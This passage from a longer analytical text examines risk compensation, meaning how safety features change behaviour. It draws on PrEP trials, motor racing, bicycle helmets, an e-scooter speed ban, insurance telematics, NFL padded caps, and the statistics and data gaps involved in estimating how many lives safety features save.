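A later experiment with maize gave a different result, in which the gains from improved seed and from farmers' effort depended on each other. *Low-Quality Seeds, Labor Supply and Economic Returns* (Bulte, Di Falco and colleagues, 2023) found that improved seed raised harvests for Tanzanian farmers who knew they had it, but much less for farmers who were unsure, mainly because the unsure farmers put in less labour.

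### HIV prevention in blind trials

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid infection. Users who feel protected may stop using condoms, which would raise their exposure to HIV and to other sexually transmitted infections that PrEP does not prevent. According to *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour*, the American regulator approved the first PrEP drug in 2012 based mainly on three placebo-controlled trials, which showed no evidence of such risk compensation. But the participants did not know whether they were taking the drug or whether it worked, so they had little reason to change their behaviour.

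Surveys suggested that people might behave differently with a drug they trusted. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* cites a French study in which up to 27% of the men who replied said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less. The European Medicines Agency concluded that placebo trials before licensing cannot assess the effect on condom use.

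Researchers can still learn something from a blind trial by asking participants what they think they are taking. Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski (2023), in *Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination*, set out when this works. The ideal would be a trial with four groups, in which researchers tell people at random that they have had the vaccine or not, whatever the truth. Researchers have done this with nicotine, alcohol, caffeine and nausea treatments, but with a vaccine the lie could lead people into danger. Stensrud and colleagues show that the answers to a question about belief can replace the lie. For any treatment and belief,

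risk = sum over types of people of (risk among people of that type with that treatment and belief × that type's share of all participants)

where people of the same type have the same recorded characteristics, such as age. The formula requires that nothing unrecorded affects both what people believe and whether they fall ill. It also requires some people of every type to hold each belief, in both the vaccine and the placebo group.

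People may infer from a sore arm or a fever that they have had the real vaccine, and Stensrud and colleagues extend the formula to allow for side effects. It also matters when people are asked whether they think they had the vaccine. Those who have stayed healthy for months may guess correctly because the vaccine is working, in which case their belief is a result of protection and not a cause of behaviour.

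In iPrEx, a placebo trial of PrEP among men who have sex with men and transgender women, researchers asked participants after 12 weeks which treatment they thought they were taking. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* reports that, before starting the pills, those who believed they had the drug had more partners with whom they were the receptive partner in anal sex than those who believed they had the placebo, an average of 12.8 against 7.7. Comparing the two groups' behaviour only after they started the pills would have mistaken this earlier difference for an effect of belief.

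The researchers therefore looked at changes over time. Receptive sex without a condom did not increase more among people who believed they had the drug (ratio 0.9, range 0.6 to 1.4), though the range is consistent with a 40% increase. It also did not fall when they stopped taking the pills. *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* (Dunn and Glidden, 2015) adds that the comparison included 553 people who thought they had the drug and 223 who thought they had the placebo, but left out 1,429 who made no guess. In addition, no one in the trial yet knew how well the drug worked. People who suspect they are taking a pill that might work may have much less reason to give up condoms than people who know they are taking one that does.

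### HIV prevention in open trials

In the English trial reported in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (2016), McCormack, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 544 men who had recently had anal sex without a condom to start PrEP immediately or after a year. Everyone knew which group they were in. The trial was a pilot for a 5,000-person trial, but the difference in HIV infections between the groups was so large that in October 2014 the steering committee recommended offering PrEP to all the men still waiting.

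Three men in the immediate group became infected, compared with 20 in the deferred group, a reduction of 86% after allowing for the time each group spent in the trial (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%). If men who were already infected when they enrolled are included, the figures are 5 and 21, a reduction of 78%. The three men in the immediate group who became infected after enrolling had apparently either not been taking the pills or caught HIV before starting them. Any increase in risk-taking had not cancelled the protection. For the immediate group to have as many infections as the deferred group, its exposure would have had to rise about sevenfold (1 / 0.14 = 7.1), on top of any rise that had already happened.

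The reduction was larger than in any placebo trial, so a researcher who took a placebo trial's result as the engineering effect would calculate f as positive. The reduction was probably larger because people take pills more reliably when they know the pills are real. All 52 men whose blood was tested after they said they were taking the drug had it in their blood, while such claims were less reliable in the placebo trials. Taking the pill is also behaviour, and in PROUD it seems to have added more protection than any extra risk-taking removed. The sign of f therefore depends on whether the engineering effect is defined as the protection from taking the pill or from being prescribed it.

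The evidence on sexual behaviour is mixed. A year into the trial, the two groups reported similar numbers of partners overall, but 21% of men in the immediate group and 12% in the deferred group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners. Only 406 men returned the one-year questionnaire, and too few completed the monthly questionnaires for McCormack and colleagues to use them.

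Other infections are a more objective check because PrEP does not prevent them, so a change in how many men catch them must come from behaviour, as with collisions in a study of air bags. Clinics diagnosed a bacterial infection in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group. But men on PrEP had more tests (4.2 on average against 3.6) because they visited the clinic more often to collect their pills. After adjusting for this, the odds of an infection were 7% higher with PrEP, with a range from 22% lower to 46% higher. If men who took more risks also asked for more tests, the adjustment would remove part of a real increase.

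*Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (Toh, Lépine and colleagues, 2025) studied women in Dakar, Senegal, who had a financial motive to take more risk because clients pay more for sex without a condom. The trial randomly assigned 500 women to immediate or delayed referral for PrEP. By the end, 46% of the immediate group and 11% of the delayed group were using it. Immediate referral raised the share of women who had used a condom with all of their last three clients by 11 percentage points (range 1 to 21).

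Only 308 of the 500 women were in the final analysis, and their answers about condom use may be unreliable. When Toh and colleagues used an indirect method that did not require a woman to reveal her own answer, estimated condom use in the delayed group was about 15 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. The women also received advice to keep using condoms, so the trial measured the effect of a health service and not only of a pill. They did not have much confidence in the pill alone. Among users, 38% thought infection very unlikely with PrEP alone, about the same as with a condom alone (40%), while 91% thought it very unlikely with both.

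*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* reports a similar problem in a study that measured unprotected sex by testing for traces of semen instead of relying on what women said. Unprotected sex did not increase, but at some visits fewer than half of the women said they had taken all their pills in the previous week. They may not have felt protected, in which case Hedlund would not expect their behaviour to change.

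### Whether "risk compensation" is the right term

*Give PrEP a chance* argues that evidence of risk compensation should be a loss of protection against HIV, but that most studies count any drop in condom use, or any rise in partners or other infections, as compensation. It also argues that the term carries a moral judgement about sex. One published objection to providing PrEP cited "people's own responsibility to use a condom". People had raised similar fears about the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment and needle exchanges.

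Some people's feelings change more than their behaviour. In interviews with 41 participants in PROUD, about half reported taking more risks, but all of them had sometimes had sex without condoms before the trial. Participants in a follow-up to iPrEx described relief from constant worry about HIV, and some who had expected to give up condoms did not.

The critics are right that a fall in condom use does not show that PrEP is failing. In PROUD, a minority of men may have taken more risks while the group as a whole had far fewer HIV infections. But a health service also has to treat gonorrhoea and syphilis, so an increase in those infections should be counted as a harm, whatever researchers call the behaviour behind it. PrEP could also reduce them, because regular clinic visits lead to earlier diagnosis and treatment. Researchers need to count these infections to find out whether the total rises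 or falls.

An open trial could miss a change in behaviour that happens in both of its groups, because comparing the groups cancels it out. For example, people who don't take PrEP may use condoms less because they believe HIV has become rarer or easier to avoid. Toh and colleagues also note that risk compensation seems more evident in recent studies of men who have sex with men, which fits the idea that people change their behaviour more as they learn how well the drug works.

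### Why researchers seldom vary belief

Researchers can make placebo versions of some physical devices, as they do with pills. Bulte and colleagues mention a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo that gave some households a placebo water filter. The real filter produced cleaner water but did not prevent significantly more diarrhoea. Antilock brakes would be much harder to disguise, because drivers would feel the pedal vibrate the first time the system came on. An air bag stays out of sight until a crash, but ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers fit some cars with empty covers and tell drivers they have a three-in-four chance of having a real air bag.

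In the invented two-by-two trial, such drivers suffer 13 injuries per thousand, against 10 among placebo users with low odds, so the trial itself would cause the extra 3. The problem is worse once researchers know that a feature works, because they can no longer justify giving anyone a placebo. Dunn and Glidden describe this problem for PrEP, where researchers would have to compare a new daily pill with the existing one. To show that the new pill was not much worse, a conventional trial would need 844 infections, which would mean following about 19,000 people for two years. A trial that gives everyone an effective drug also reveals little about how people behave without one.

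Telling participants their odds of getting the treatment may not change what they believe, because some may ignore the odds and others may work out from side effects which treatment they got. Doctors who know the odds may treat patients differently, so Chassang and colleagues recommend hiding the odds from them too. Beliefs also take time to settle. The women in Dakar had been on PrEP for three to eight months at most, and the main comparison in PROUD lasted a year, about as long as Swedish drivers took to become less cautious again after the change to driving on the right. In most trials, the response might still be growing when the researchers stop measuring.

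The largest practical obstacle is the number of participants needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 13 injuries per thousand, researchers would need about 20,000 people in each of the two placebo groups. Few developers of a safety feature could afford that. Researchers who record behaviour directly need far fewer participants, because driving speed or condom use can change for everyone in a trial, while only a few people are injured.

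## Measuring the behaviour itself

When harm is too rare to count, researchers instead use a proxy measure, which is an observable behaviour such as speed. They measure how much the behaviour changes when people get the feature, then estimate how much harm a change of that size should cause.

For speed, they can use a standard model that Choi, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Do E-Scooter Speed Governance Policies Reduce Harsh Acceleration and Deceleration?*, take from Elvik's work. In this model, a 10% rise in average speed leads to about 20% more injury crashes, so crashes grow roughly with the square of speed:

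crashes with the feature / crashes without it = (1 − engineering effect) × (new speed / old speed)²

Suppose a feature would cut injury crashes by 15% if everyone drove as before, but drivers who have it go 3% faster. The ratio of injury crashes with the feature to those without it is then 0.85 × 1.03² ≈ 0.902. The net reduction is 9.8%, and f is about −0.35.

The calculation is only as reliable as its two links, from feature to behaviour and from behaviour to harm. The first is easier to test, because researchers can lend people the feature, assign it at random or compare places that got it at different times. To test the second, they also need crash records to see whether people who show more of the behaviour crash more often. Even if they do, the behaviour may not be the cause. Drivers who brake harshly may crash more because they work in crowded cities, in which case teaching them to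 brake gently would prevent few crashes.

The feature can also change how dangerous the behaviour is. The Oslo taxis with antilock brakes followed other vehicles more closely, but on a wet road a short gap is less dangerous for a car that stops sooner. A researcher who estimated the risk of short gaps from records of all cars might therefore overstate the harm.

### Motor racing

Racing has unusually complete records of behaviour and harm. Officials log every car, lap and crash, and organisers change the safety rules on known dates. In *Safety at the racetrack*, O'Roark notes that NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, postpones races when it rains and has no drunk drivers.

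Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers had more accidents as cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. Sobel and Nesbit found the same pattern in five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, so a changing field of drivers is less likely to explain the result.

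Total injuries still fell. If a 10% improvement means 10% fewer injuries per accident, and 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents, injuries fall to 0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their old level, and f is about −0.18. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2014) reports that Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found a stronger response, up to 3.8% more recklessness for the same improvement. With 3.8% and the same assumptions, f would be about −0.34.

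Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied one large change: NASCAR's requirement that drivers wear a restraint that stops the head snapping forward in a crash. Like an air bag, the restraint can affect the number of accidents only by changing how people drive. Accidents per race went up, and so did the risk to spectators and pit crews, but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared. If a device prevents 95% of serious injuries in a crash, drivers would have to crash 20 times as often to cancel the benefit. For the drivers, f was therefore close to 0 even though their behaviour had changed, and most of the harm from that change fell on other people.

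The timing of the rule does not prove that it caused the extra accidents. The rule applied to every NASCAR driver, so there was no group without the restraint to compare with, and other things change between seasons. For example, Building Speed argues that the series' later play-off format rewards riskier driving. Maness's study has the same problem, and one of the improvements it covers was a redesigned car, which may have handled differently.

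The estimate from Formula One is much larger. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) concludes that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which puts f at about −1. The estimate is based on few casualties because there were only about a dozen championship races a year.

The response in Formula One was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened, whereas Elvik expected people to respond more to features that prevent accidents. One reason for the difference may be that racing drivers don't pay for repairs. The measure can also be misleading, because a season with many harmless spins has more accidents and fewer deaths per accident, which can make it look as if the cars became safer and the drivers bolder when neither happened.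 For more recent rules, *Statistical Analysis of the Impact of FIA Regulations on Safety, Racing Dynamics* (2024) links new crash structures and cockpit protection to fewer severe injuries, but the evidence is correlational.

Racing also shows how a proxy can improve while the danger it stands for does not. In May 1987 a car at the Talladega track took off at 210 mph and tore down 100 feet of fencing in front of the grandstand. NASCAR responded by fitting plates that restrict airflow to the engine at its two fastest tracks. Qualifying speeds fell from a peak of nearly 213 mph to an average of just under 187 mph in 2000 and 2001. Judged by speed alone, this was a large gain for everyone. But drivers complained that the plates made huge pile-ups inevitable, and in October 2001 a last-lap crash at Talladega eliminated 16 of the 43 cars. O'Roark connects the complaint to Lave's 1985 argument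 that differences in speed between cars, rather than speed itself, kill people on ordinary roads. If Lave was right, average speed is a poor proxy for danger.

Racing drivers meet all of Hedlund's conditions for risk compensation: they know their equipment well, it affects them directly, they win prizes for going faster, and they have great control over how they drive. Few commuters gain as much from driving faster. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), Sobel accepted that NASCAR drivers are different, but suggested that ordinary motorists would drive more carefully with no seat belt and a dagger pointing at them from the steering wheel. They probably would, but that shows only that people respond to some extreme changes.

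The racing studies are good evidence that skilled people respond to protection they understand, but they don't provide a value of f for anyone else. Racing drivers are already close to the limit of what a car can do, while a commuter with an unused margin of safety has more room to become careless, so the racing figures can't be treated as an upper limit for other drivers.

### Bicycle helmets and passing cars

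In 2007 the psychologist Ian Walker published measurements of how much room drivers left when they overtook a bicycle. He rode around Salisbury and Bristol with hidden sensors, with and without a helmet, at five set distances from the kerb. In 2,355 overtakes, drivers passed about 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore the helmet. He suggested that they saw a helmeted rider as less at risk. If so, they were responding to a safety feature meant for someone else, as drivers in Toronto did when they read the pedestrian countdowns.

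Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed the data Walker had posted online. Walker had ridden closest to the kerb, where drivers left the most room, in 35% of overtakes without a helmet but only 21% of those with one. After adjusting for this, vehicle size and city, Olivier and Walter found a 5.8 cm difference in passing distance with and without a helmet, which was still statistically significant.

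They then checked how often drivers passed closer than one metre, a common legal or recommended minimum. This happened in 5.2% of overtakes with the helmet and 4.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They repeated the analysis with other definitions of "close". In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means close passes were more common with the helmet.

| "Close" means nearer than | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
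|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.01 | 0.33–3.11 |
| 1.0 m | 1.13 | 0.76–1.68 |
| 1.5 m | 1.21 | 1.02–1.44 |
| 2.0 m | 1.46 | 1.13–1.89 |

The association between helmets and close passing is significant with a cut-off of 1.5 m but not with 1 m, although the estimates are almost the same. The main difference is the number of events. Only about 110 overtakes were closer than 1 m, and 13 were closer than 0.75 m, so the intervals in the top rows are wide. The interval for 1 m includes the estimate for 2 m.

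Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, objected that sorting the overtakes into "close" and "not close" threw away information and left too little statistical power, and argued that a slightly different cut-off would reverse the conclusion. They preferred 1.5 m, the legal minimum in Spain and Germany. Igor Radun, writing on a University of Helsinki blog, pointed out that Walker had used the 1 m cut-off himself in 2007, calling it perhaps the clearest way to illustrate the effect.

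Olivier and Walter also argued, mistakenly, that Walker's large sample raised the risk of a false positive. If helmets made no difference, a test at the usual threshold would wrongly find one about 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. Their better argument is that a large sample makes it possible to detect differences too small to matter. They found that the helmet made a statistically significant difference only among overtakes wider than 2 m, where the difference was 7 cm. A driver who leaves 2.1 m instead of 2.2 m has probably not endangered anyone.

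The dispute is therefore about how behaviour affects harm, which neither side could test. Collisions happen at a distance of zero, and Walker recorded only two overtakes closer than half a metre, both without the helmet. If drivers take the same few centimetres off every pass, the rare near misses become collisions, but if they do so only when they have plenty of room, no one is hit. More rides with the same sensors would help, as would records of cyclists hit by overtaking cars.

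The first link is also uncertain. Radun notes that Walker knew the hypothesis while he was riding, so small movements of his head might have influenced drivers, and that he seems to have decided alone which overtakes to exclude. To Radun's knowledge, nobody has replicated the finding. Radun has published with Olivier and so is not neutral, but these criticisms concern the study's design and do not depend on who makes them.

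Cyclists might also take more risks themselves when they wear a helmet. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun, Olivier and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of this. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten studies, helmet wearers rode more safely than other cyclists. But cautious people are more likely to wear a helmet, so comparing wearers with non-wearers can hide a response, as it did with air-bag buyers. Counting studies also gives a weak survey the same weight as a good experiment. Based on this review, a large response among riders is unlikely, but there could still be a small one.

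### An e-scooter ban and 19.5 million trips

With electronic records, researchers can study every user instead of collecting data from a bicycle. Choi and colleagues obtained data from Swing, a South Korean e-scooter rental company. Its riders could choose between an economy mode limited to about 20 km/h, a standard mode limited to about 25 km/h and a turbo mode with no such limit. The scooters were otherwise identical. From February to November 2023, about a million people made 19.5 million trips in 52 cities, slightly over half of them in turbo mode. In December, after guidance from the regulator, Swing removed turbo mode everywhere.

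The software guaranteed that riders would go slower, but Choi and colleagues wanted to know whether they would also accelerate and brake less harshly, or make up for the lost speed by riding more aggressively. Because the ban took effect in every city at once, they compared cities by turbo's share of trips before the ban, which ranged from 0.3% in one city to 70% in another. If removing turbo reduced harsh riding, the drop should have been largest where turbo had been most popular.

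After the ban, in a city with the average turbo share, the proportion of trips with a harsh acceleration fell by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 9), and the proportion with a harsh deceleration fell by 5.3 points (about 1 to 9). The two kinds of city had followed similar trends in the three months before the ban.

To look for offsetting, the researchers compared 24,357 people who had used turbo before the ban and rode limited scooters after it with 79,700 people who had only ever used the limited modes. On limited scooters, harsh events among the former turbo users rose by a negligible 0.04 to 0.06 of a standard deviation relative to the other group. Choi and colleagues explain this with Hedlund's idea that people seldom offset a change they do not notice. But the former turbo users had been choosing turbo for half of their trips, so many must have noticed when it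 vanished. Hedlund's condition about control fits better, since the software left them little room to respond.

The definition of "harsh" weakens the result. The scooters recorded their speed only about every ten seconds, and an event counted as harsh if the speed changed by more than 0.5 metres per second squared between readings. Over ten seconds that is a change of 18 km/h, so a rider who pulls away from a traffic light and reaches 20 km/h ten seconds later is counted as accelerating harshly. Sudden braking that lasts two seconds may not register. A scooter with a lower top speed also has fewer chances to change speed by 18 km/h, however its rider behaves, which may be why economy mode produced only 0.02 harsh accelerations per trip against 0.48 in turbo. The measured fall may therefore be largely another consequence of the lower top speed.

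Choi and colleagues also could not link the trips to injuries. Research on car drivers has found that harsh braking and acceleration are useful signs of crash risk, but nobody has shown that this cruder measure predicts scooter injuries. They had only one month of data after the ban, and left for later work whether people rode less or found faster scooters elsewhere. They cite mixed results from Finland. In Tampere, a 15 km/h limit at night was not associated with fewer injuries, but in Helsinki, injuries per ride fell by about half after the city introduced daytime and night-time limits together with a ban on riding on weekend nights.

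### When drivers know they are being recorded

Car insurers now collect similar records, called telematics, from a box in the car or a phone app. *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style?* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024) examines one app that gives each trip four scores out of 100, for phone use, speeding, risky manoeuvres such as harsh braking, and driving conditions. The insurer decides how much each score counts towards the total, so the total can rise without a matching fall in crash risk. The conditions score drops when people drive at night or in the rush hour, so a nurse who moves from night shifts to day shifts could get a better score without driving any differently.

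Cevolini and colleagues found that drivers who used the app more tended to improve more, though the pattern differed between groups of drivers and over time. This may be because drivers who care about safety both use the app more and improve more. The earlier studies they describe show that the effect of monitoring depends heavily on what happens to the recordings. In a trial with company vehicles, the monitored group had 20% fewer accidents. Monitoring 85 newly licensed teenagers for 24 weeks made no significant difference, and their parents seldom looked at the website that reported on them. In another experiment, young drivers sped less while they could earn money for doing so, and sped more again when the payments stopped.

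The largest of these studies, by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, used data on more than 100,000 customers of an American insurer. Average scores for monitored drivers rose from 62 to 68 in 26 weeks. But 15% of the monitored drivers left the scheme in weeks 11 and 12, and the worst drivers had the most reason to leave. If 85 drivers score 65 and 15 score 45, the average is 62. When the 15 leave, the average rises to 65, which is half of the improvement, even though nobody's driving has changed.

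Recording can also distort estimates of f made from such data. If people drive more carefully because an insurer is scoring them, they may do so with or without the safety feature, in which case the comparison is still valid. Recording is a bigger problem if it suppresses the response itself. A driver who loses points for harsh braking can't take advantage of better brakes by braking later, so the data will show no response to the brakes, while drivers without the app may be responding a great deal. NHTSA's researchers reduced this problem on the Ohio highways by measuring cars from behind, and Walker did so by hiding his sensors. Data that a company collects routinely, without rewarding or punishing anyone, should also be less affected than data from volunteers who know a camera is pointing at them.

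### Responses that the proxy misses

People can respond to a feature in many ways, and a proxy records only one or two of them. Suppose a feature would cut harm by 10% if drivers behaved as before, and a very precise study finds that drivers with it go no faster. If they follow other cars more closely, raising their risk by 8%, and also drive 4% more miles, total harm is 0.9 × 1.08 × 1.04 = 1.01 of its old level. The feature has not reduced harm, even though the finding about speed is correct. A proxy can also miss a benefit, as when a study of partial automation records only attention and the car keeps a safer distance than the driver would.

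Researchers can miss a response even in the behaviour they measured if their estimate is imprecise. If a study finds no change in speed, give or take 2%, speeds could have risen by 2% and injury crashes by about 4%. That would cancel most of the benefit of a feature that prevents 5% of injuries. Researchers should therefore calculate the possible harm across the whole confidence interval before they call a response negligible.

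People may also change their behaviour at a time or place where nobody is measuring it. In 2022 the National Football League (NFL) made linemen, linebackers and tight ends wear Guardian Caps, padded covers that fit over the helmet, in pre-season practice. That September the league reported 52% fewer practice concussions among players who wore them. Several coaches and players worried that players who got used to hitting with their heads in practice might keep doing it in games, where nobody wore the caps.

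Rubenstein and Nesbit (2025) tested this in *Concussed* using three seasons of the league's weekly injury reports. They compared the positions that had to wear the caps with those that did not, before and after the rule. Relative to the other positions, those with caps had about 0.07 more concussions per team per game, or about 36 a season. Knee and ankle injuries, which the caps should not affect, did not change significantly.

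The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. The positions that had to wear caps accounted for only about 64 concussions a season in these data, so habits picked up in practice would have to cause more than half that many additional concussions. The data also cover only one season before the rule, so nobody can check whether the two groups of positions had been following the same trend, and some teams were already using the caps that year. It is also uncertain how much the caps protect players. In the manufacturer's laboratory tests, they absorbed 11% to 12% of the force of a hit, but two small studies of college players wearing sensors detected no difference.

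The reports do not show whether a player was hurt in practice or in a game, so Rubenstein and Nesbit cannot confirm that the extra concussions happened in games. The league would have to publish the date of each injury to settle this. Sensors worn in games as well as practice would show whether players hit harder with their heads after months in the caps.

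## Why the data are rarely collected

Most evaluators lack far more than the date of each injury. They need everything in the table below to separate the engineering effect from the behavioural response and to count the harm to other people. The right-hand column describes American road records, which are unusually detailed.

| What an evaluator needs | What ordinary records hold |
|---|---|
| Who has the feature | Manufacturers' build records list it for each car; police reports often omit it or get it wrong |
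| Whether it was on | Almost nothing; some cars log it, and the manufacturer keeps the log |
| Exposure | Total miles driven by state and month, but seldom by user, type of road or use of the feature |
| Behaviour before and after | Roadside counts of seat-belt use, and little else |
| Harm to users | Nearly every death, many injuries, few minor crashes |
| Harm to other people | The same, with the same gaps |
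| A comparison group that lasts | Older cars without the feature, until their owners scrap them |

Deaths are the best-recorded item on this list, but they are too rare for most evaluations.

### How many miles an evaluation takes

Suppose engineers calculate that a feature will cut deaths by 20%, and an evaluator wants to know whether drivers have given up half of that gain, leaving a 10% reduction (f = −0.5). The evaluator compares two equally large groups who have the feature, for example drivers who know about it and drivers who do not. The number of deaths in a group varies by chance, typically by about its square root, so a group that should have 900 deaths may easily have 870 or 930. The groups must be big enough for the real difference to stand out from this variation. If deaths in the two groups are r₁ and r₂ times what they would be without the feature, then

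deaths normally expected in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). With r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.8, the study needs 7.85 × 1.7 / 0.01, or about 1,330 deaths. It needs roughly the same number to find out whether the reduction is 10% or 20% by comparing users with people who lack the feature.

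In 2025, 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). At that rate, each group has to drive about 121 billion miles, or about 10 million cars each covering 12,000 miles in a year. In 2021, when the rate was 1.38, about 97 billion miles would have been enough, so testing a safety feature takes more driving as roads become safer.

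The figure of 121 billion miles is too low for a feature that protects only people inside the car, because the national death rate it is based on also includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, counted 21,696 deaths among car and light-truck occupants in 2012, over 2,653 billion miles. That is 0.82 deaths per 100 million miles, which raises the requirement to about 163 billion miles per group.

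Halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of deaths needed to detect it. If a feature prevents 10% of deaths, as Evans estimated for air bags, testing whether drivers have given up half the benefit takes about 5,800 expected deaths in each group. At the 2025 death rate, each group would have to drive about 530 billion miles, a sixth of all the miles Americans drove that year.

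Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem before launch. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that test cars would have to drive millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in avoiding deaths and injuries. They concluded that developers need other ways of testing.

Counting injuries instead of deaths requires far fewer miles of driving. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, cites an NHTSA estimate that crashes injured 2.38 million Americans in 2022. That is about 75 injuries for every 100 million miles driven, so 1,330 injuries would occur in about 1.8 billion miles. But the police miss many minor injuries, and a feature can affect injuries and deaths differently, as antilock brakes did.

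### Comparison groups that disappear

Evaluators also need to compare people who have the feature with people who don't, which becomes harder once a law requires it in new cars. By 2012 every new American car and light truck had electronic stability control, but according to Kahane only about a fifth of those on the road did. From then on, researchers could compare the newest cars only with older ones, which differ in many other ways.

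The same thing can happen without a law. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and eleven carmakers pool data through MITRE, reports that five driver-assistance features had passed 90% market penetration by 2023, when none had been above 75% in its 2021 report. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) had too few unequipped cars from model year 2020 onwards to compare with equipped ones. Newer cars crash less often for other reasons too, so the analysts assumed that the trend across model years 2015 to 2019 had continued, and subtracted it. If the trend changed, the estimates for recent cars are wrong.

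A comparison group may disappear before people have finished adapting. An evaluator with only the first few years of data on antilock brakes would have estimated a rise in fatal run-off-road crashes about three times as large as the rise seen in later data.

### Usage data, liability and privacy

Police officers rarely know whether a driver-assistance feature was on, so PARTS had to count every car built with a feature as using it. Lane-keeping assistance was associated with 5% fewer crashes in which a single car left the road, and the analysts suggest that the figure may be low partly because some drivers switched the feature off. If half of the drivers had switched it off, the reduction among the rest would be about 10%. Without usage records, an evaluator can't tell whether a feature has little effect or works well but is often switched off.

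Manufacturers hold some of these records but have reasons not to publish them. If a company finds that its customers are looking at their phones, people who sue it can use that finding as evidence. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot. The records can also help a manufacturer by showing that a driver ignored warnings, but it can use them selectively in court without giving researchers the whole set. A company that never studies how its customers behave has no damaging findings to disclose. Fear of liability affects public bodies too, as it did in the American crosswalk study.

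Privacy law limits what outsiders can collect. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in an American car's crash recorder the property of the owner or lessee. Safety researchers can retrieve it without consent, but only if they do not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number. PARTS used that number to match crash reports to the equipment on each car. The protection is reasonable, since a record detailed enough to show how someone drives also shows where they go, but it means that a researcher who wants to link behaviour, equipment and injuries usually needs each driver's agreement or a trusted intermediary.

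### The cost of withholding protection

Random assignment would solve many of these problems, but people in the control group could die because they didn't have the feature. With the 1,330 expected deaths per group in the power calculation, a feature that prevents 20% of deaths would have saved about 270 people in the control group. If drivers' behaviour has cut the benefit to 10%, it would have saved about 130.

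The objection to withholding a safety feature is weaker when nobody knows whether the feature works, or when there is not enough of it for everyone. It becomes stronger as results come in. In the English HIV prevention trial, offering the drug early to the men still waiting was right for them, but it ended the comparison that could have shown whether their behaviour changed over several years.

### Counting lives saved without behavioural data

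None of these gaps stops a regulator from publishing the number of lives its rules have saved. NHTSA's model starts from the deaths in FARS and uses the agency's earlier evaluations to work out how many more people would have died without each feature:

deaths without the feature = recorded deaths / (1 − effectiveness)

If belts cut the risk of death by 45% and 100 people die wearing them, then about 182 would have died without belts (100 / 0.55), so belts saved about 82 people. Kahane calls this inference "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the 82.

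For a car with several features, the model removes them one at a time, starting with the newest. In Kahane's example, 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags. Air bags cut such deaths by 25.3%, so without them 510 drivers would have died. Without belts as well, which cut deaths by 42%, the number would have been 879, and if the cars had also lacked energy-absorbing steering columns (12.1%), it would have been 1,000. Together the three features saved 619 drivers.

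The method gives an estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. The order in which the model removes the features affects the share credited to each one but not the total. Kahane credits belts with saving 15,485 lives in 2012. NHTSA's official figure for that year is 12,174, because it counts only the lives that would have been lost if people had stopped wearing belts and kept every other feature.

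The model assumes that without the features people would have driven the same distance with "the same driving behaviors". Kahane acknowledges that this is hypothetical. If deaths had climbed towards 61,000 a year, the public might have demanded stricter licensing or lower speed limits, and some people might have stayed home on weekend nights.

Risk compensation would also reduce the total number of lives saved. Suppose wearing a belt leads people to drive in a way that raises their risk of death by 10%. The first example's estimate of 182 deaths without belts would then fall to 182 / 1.1 = 165, and the number of people saved would fall from 82 to 65. For car and light-truck occupants in 2012, the model compares 21,696 actual deaths with 49,214 that would have occurred without the features. If the features had made driving 10% more dangerous, the number saved would fall from about 27,500 to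 23,000. Driving would have had to become 127% more dangerous to cancel the whole benefit, which is hard to believe. The model is therefore good evidence that the features together saved many lives, but it does not reliably show the exact number.

The effectiveness figures for stability control and other crash-avoidance features come from crash counts, so they already include some of the drivers' response, while the figures for belts and air bags mostly do not include it.

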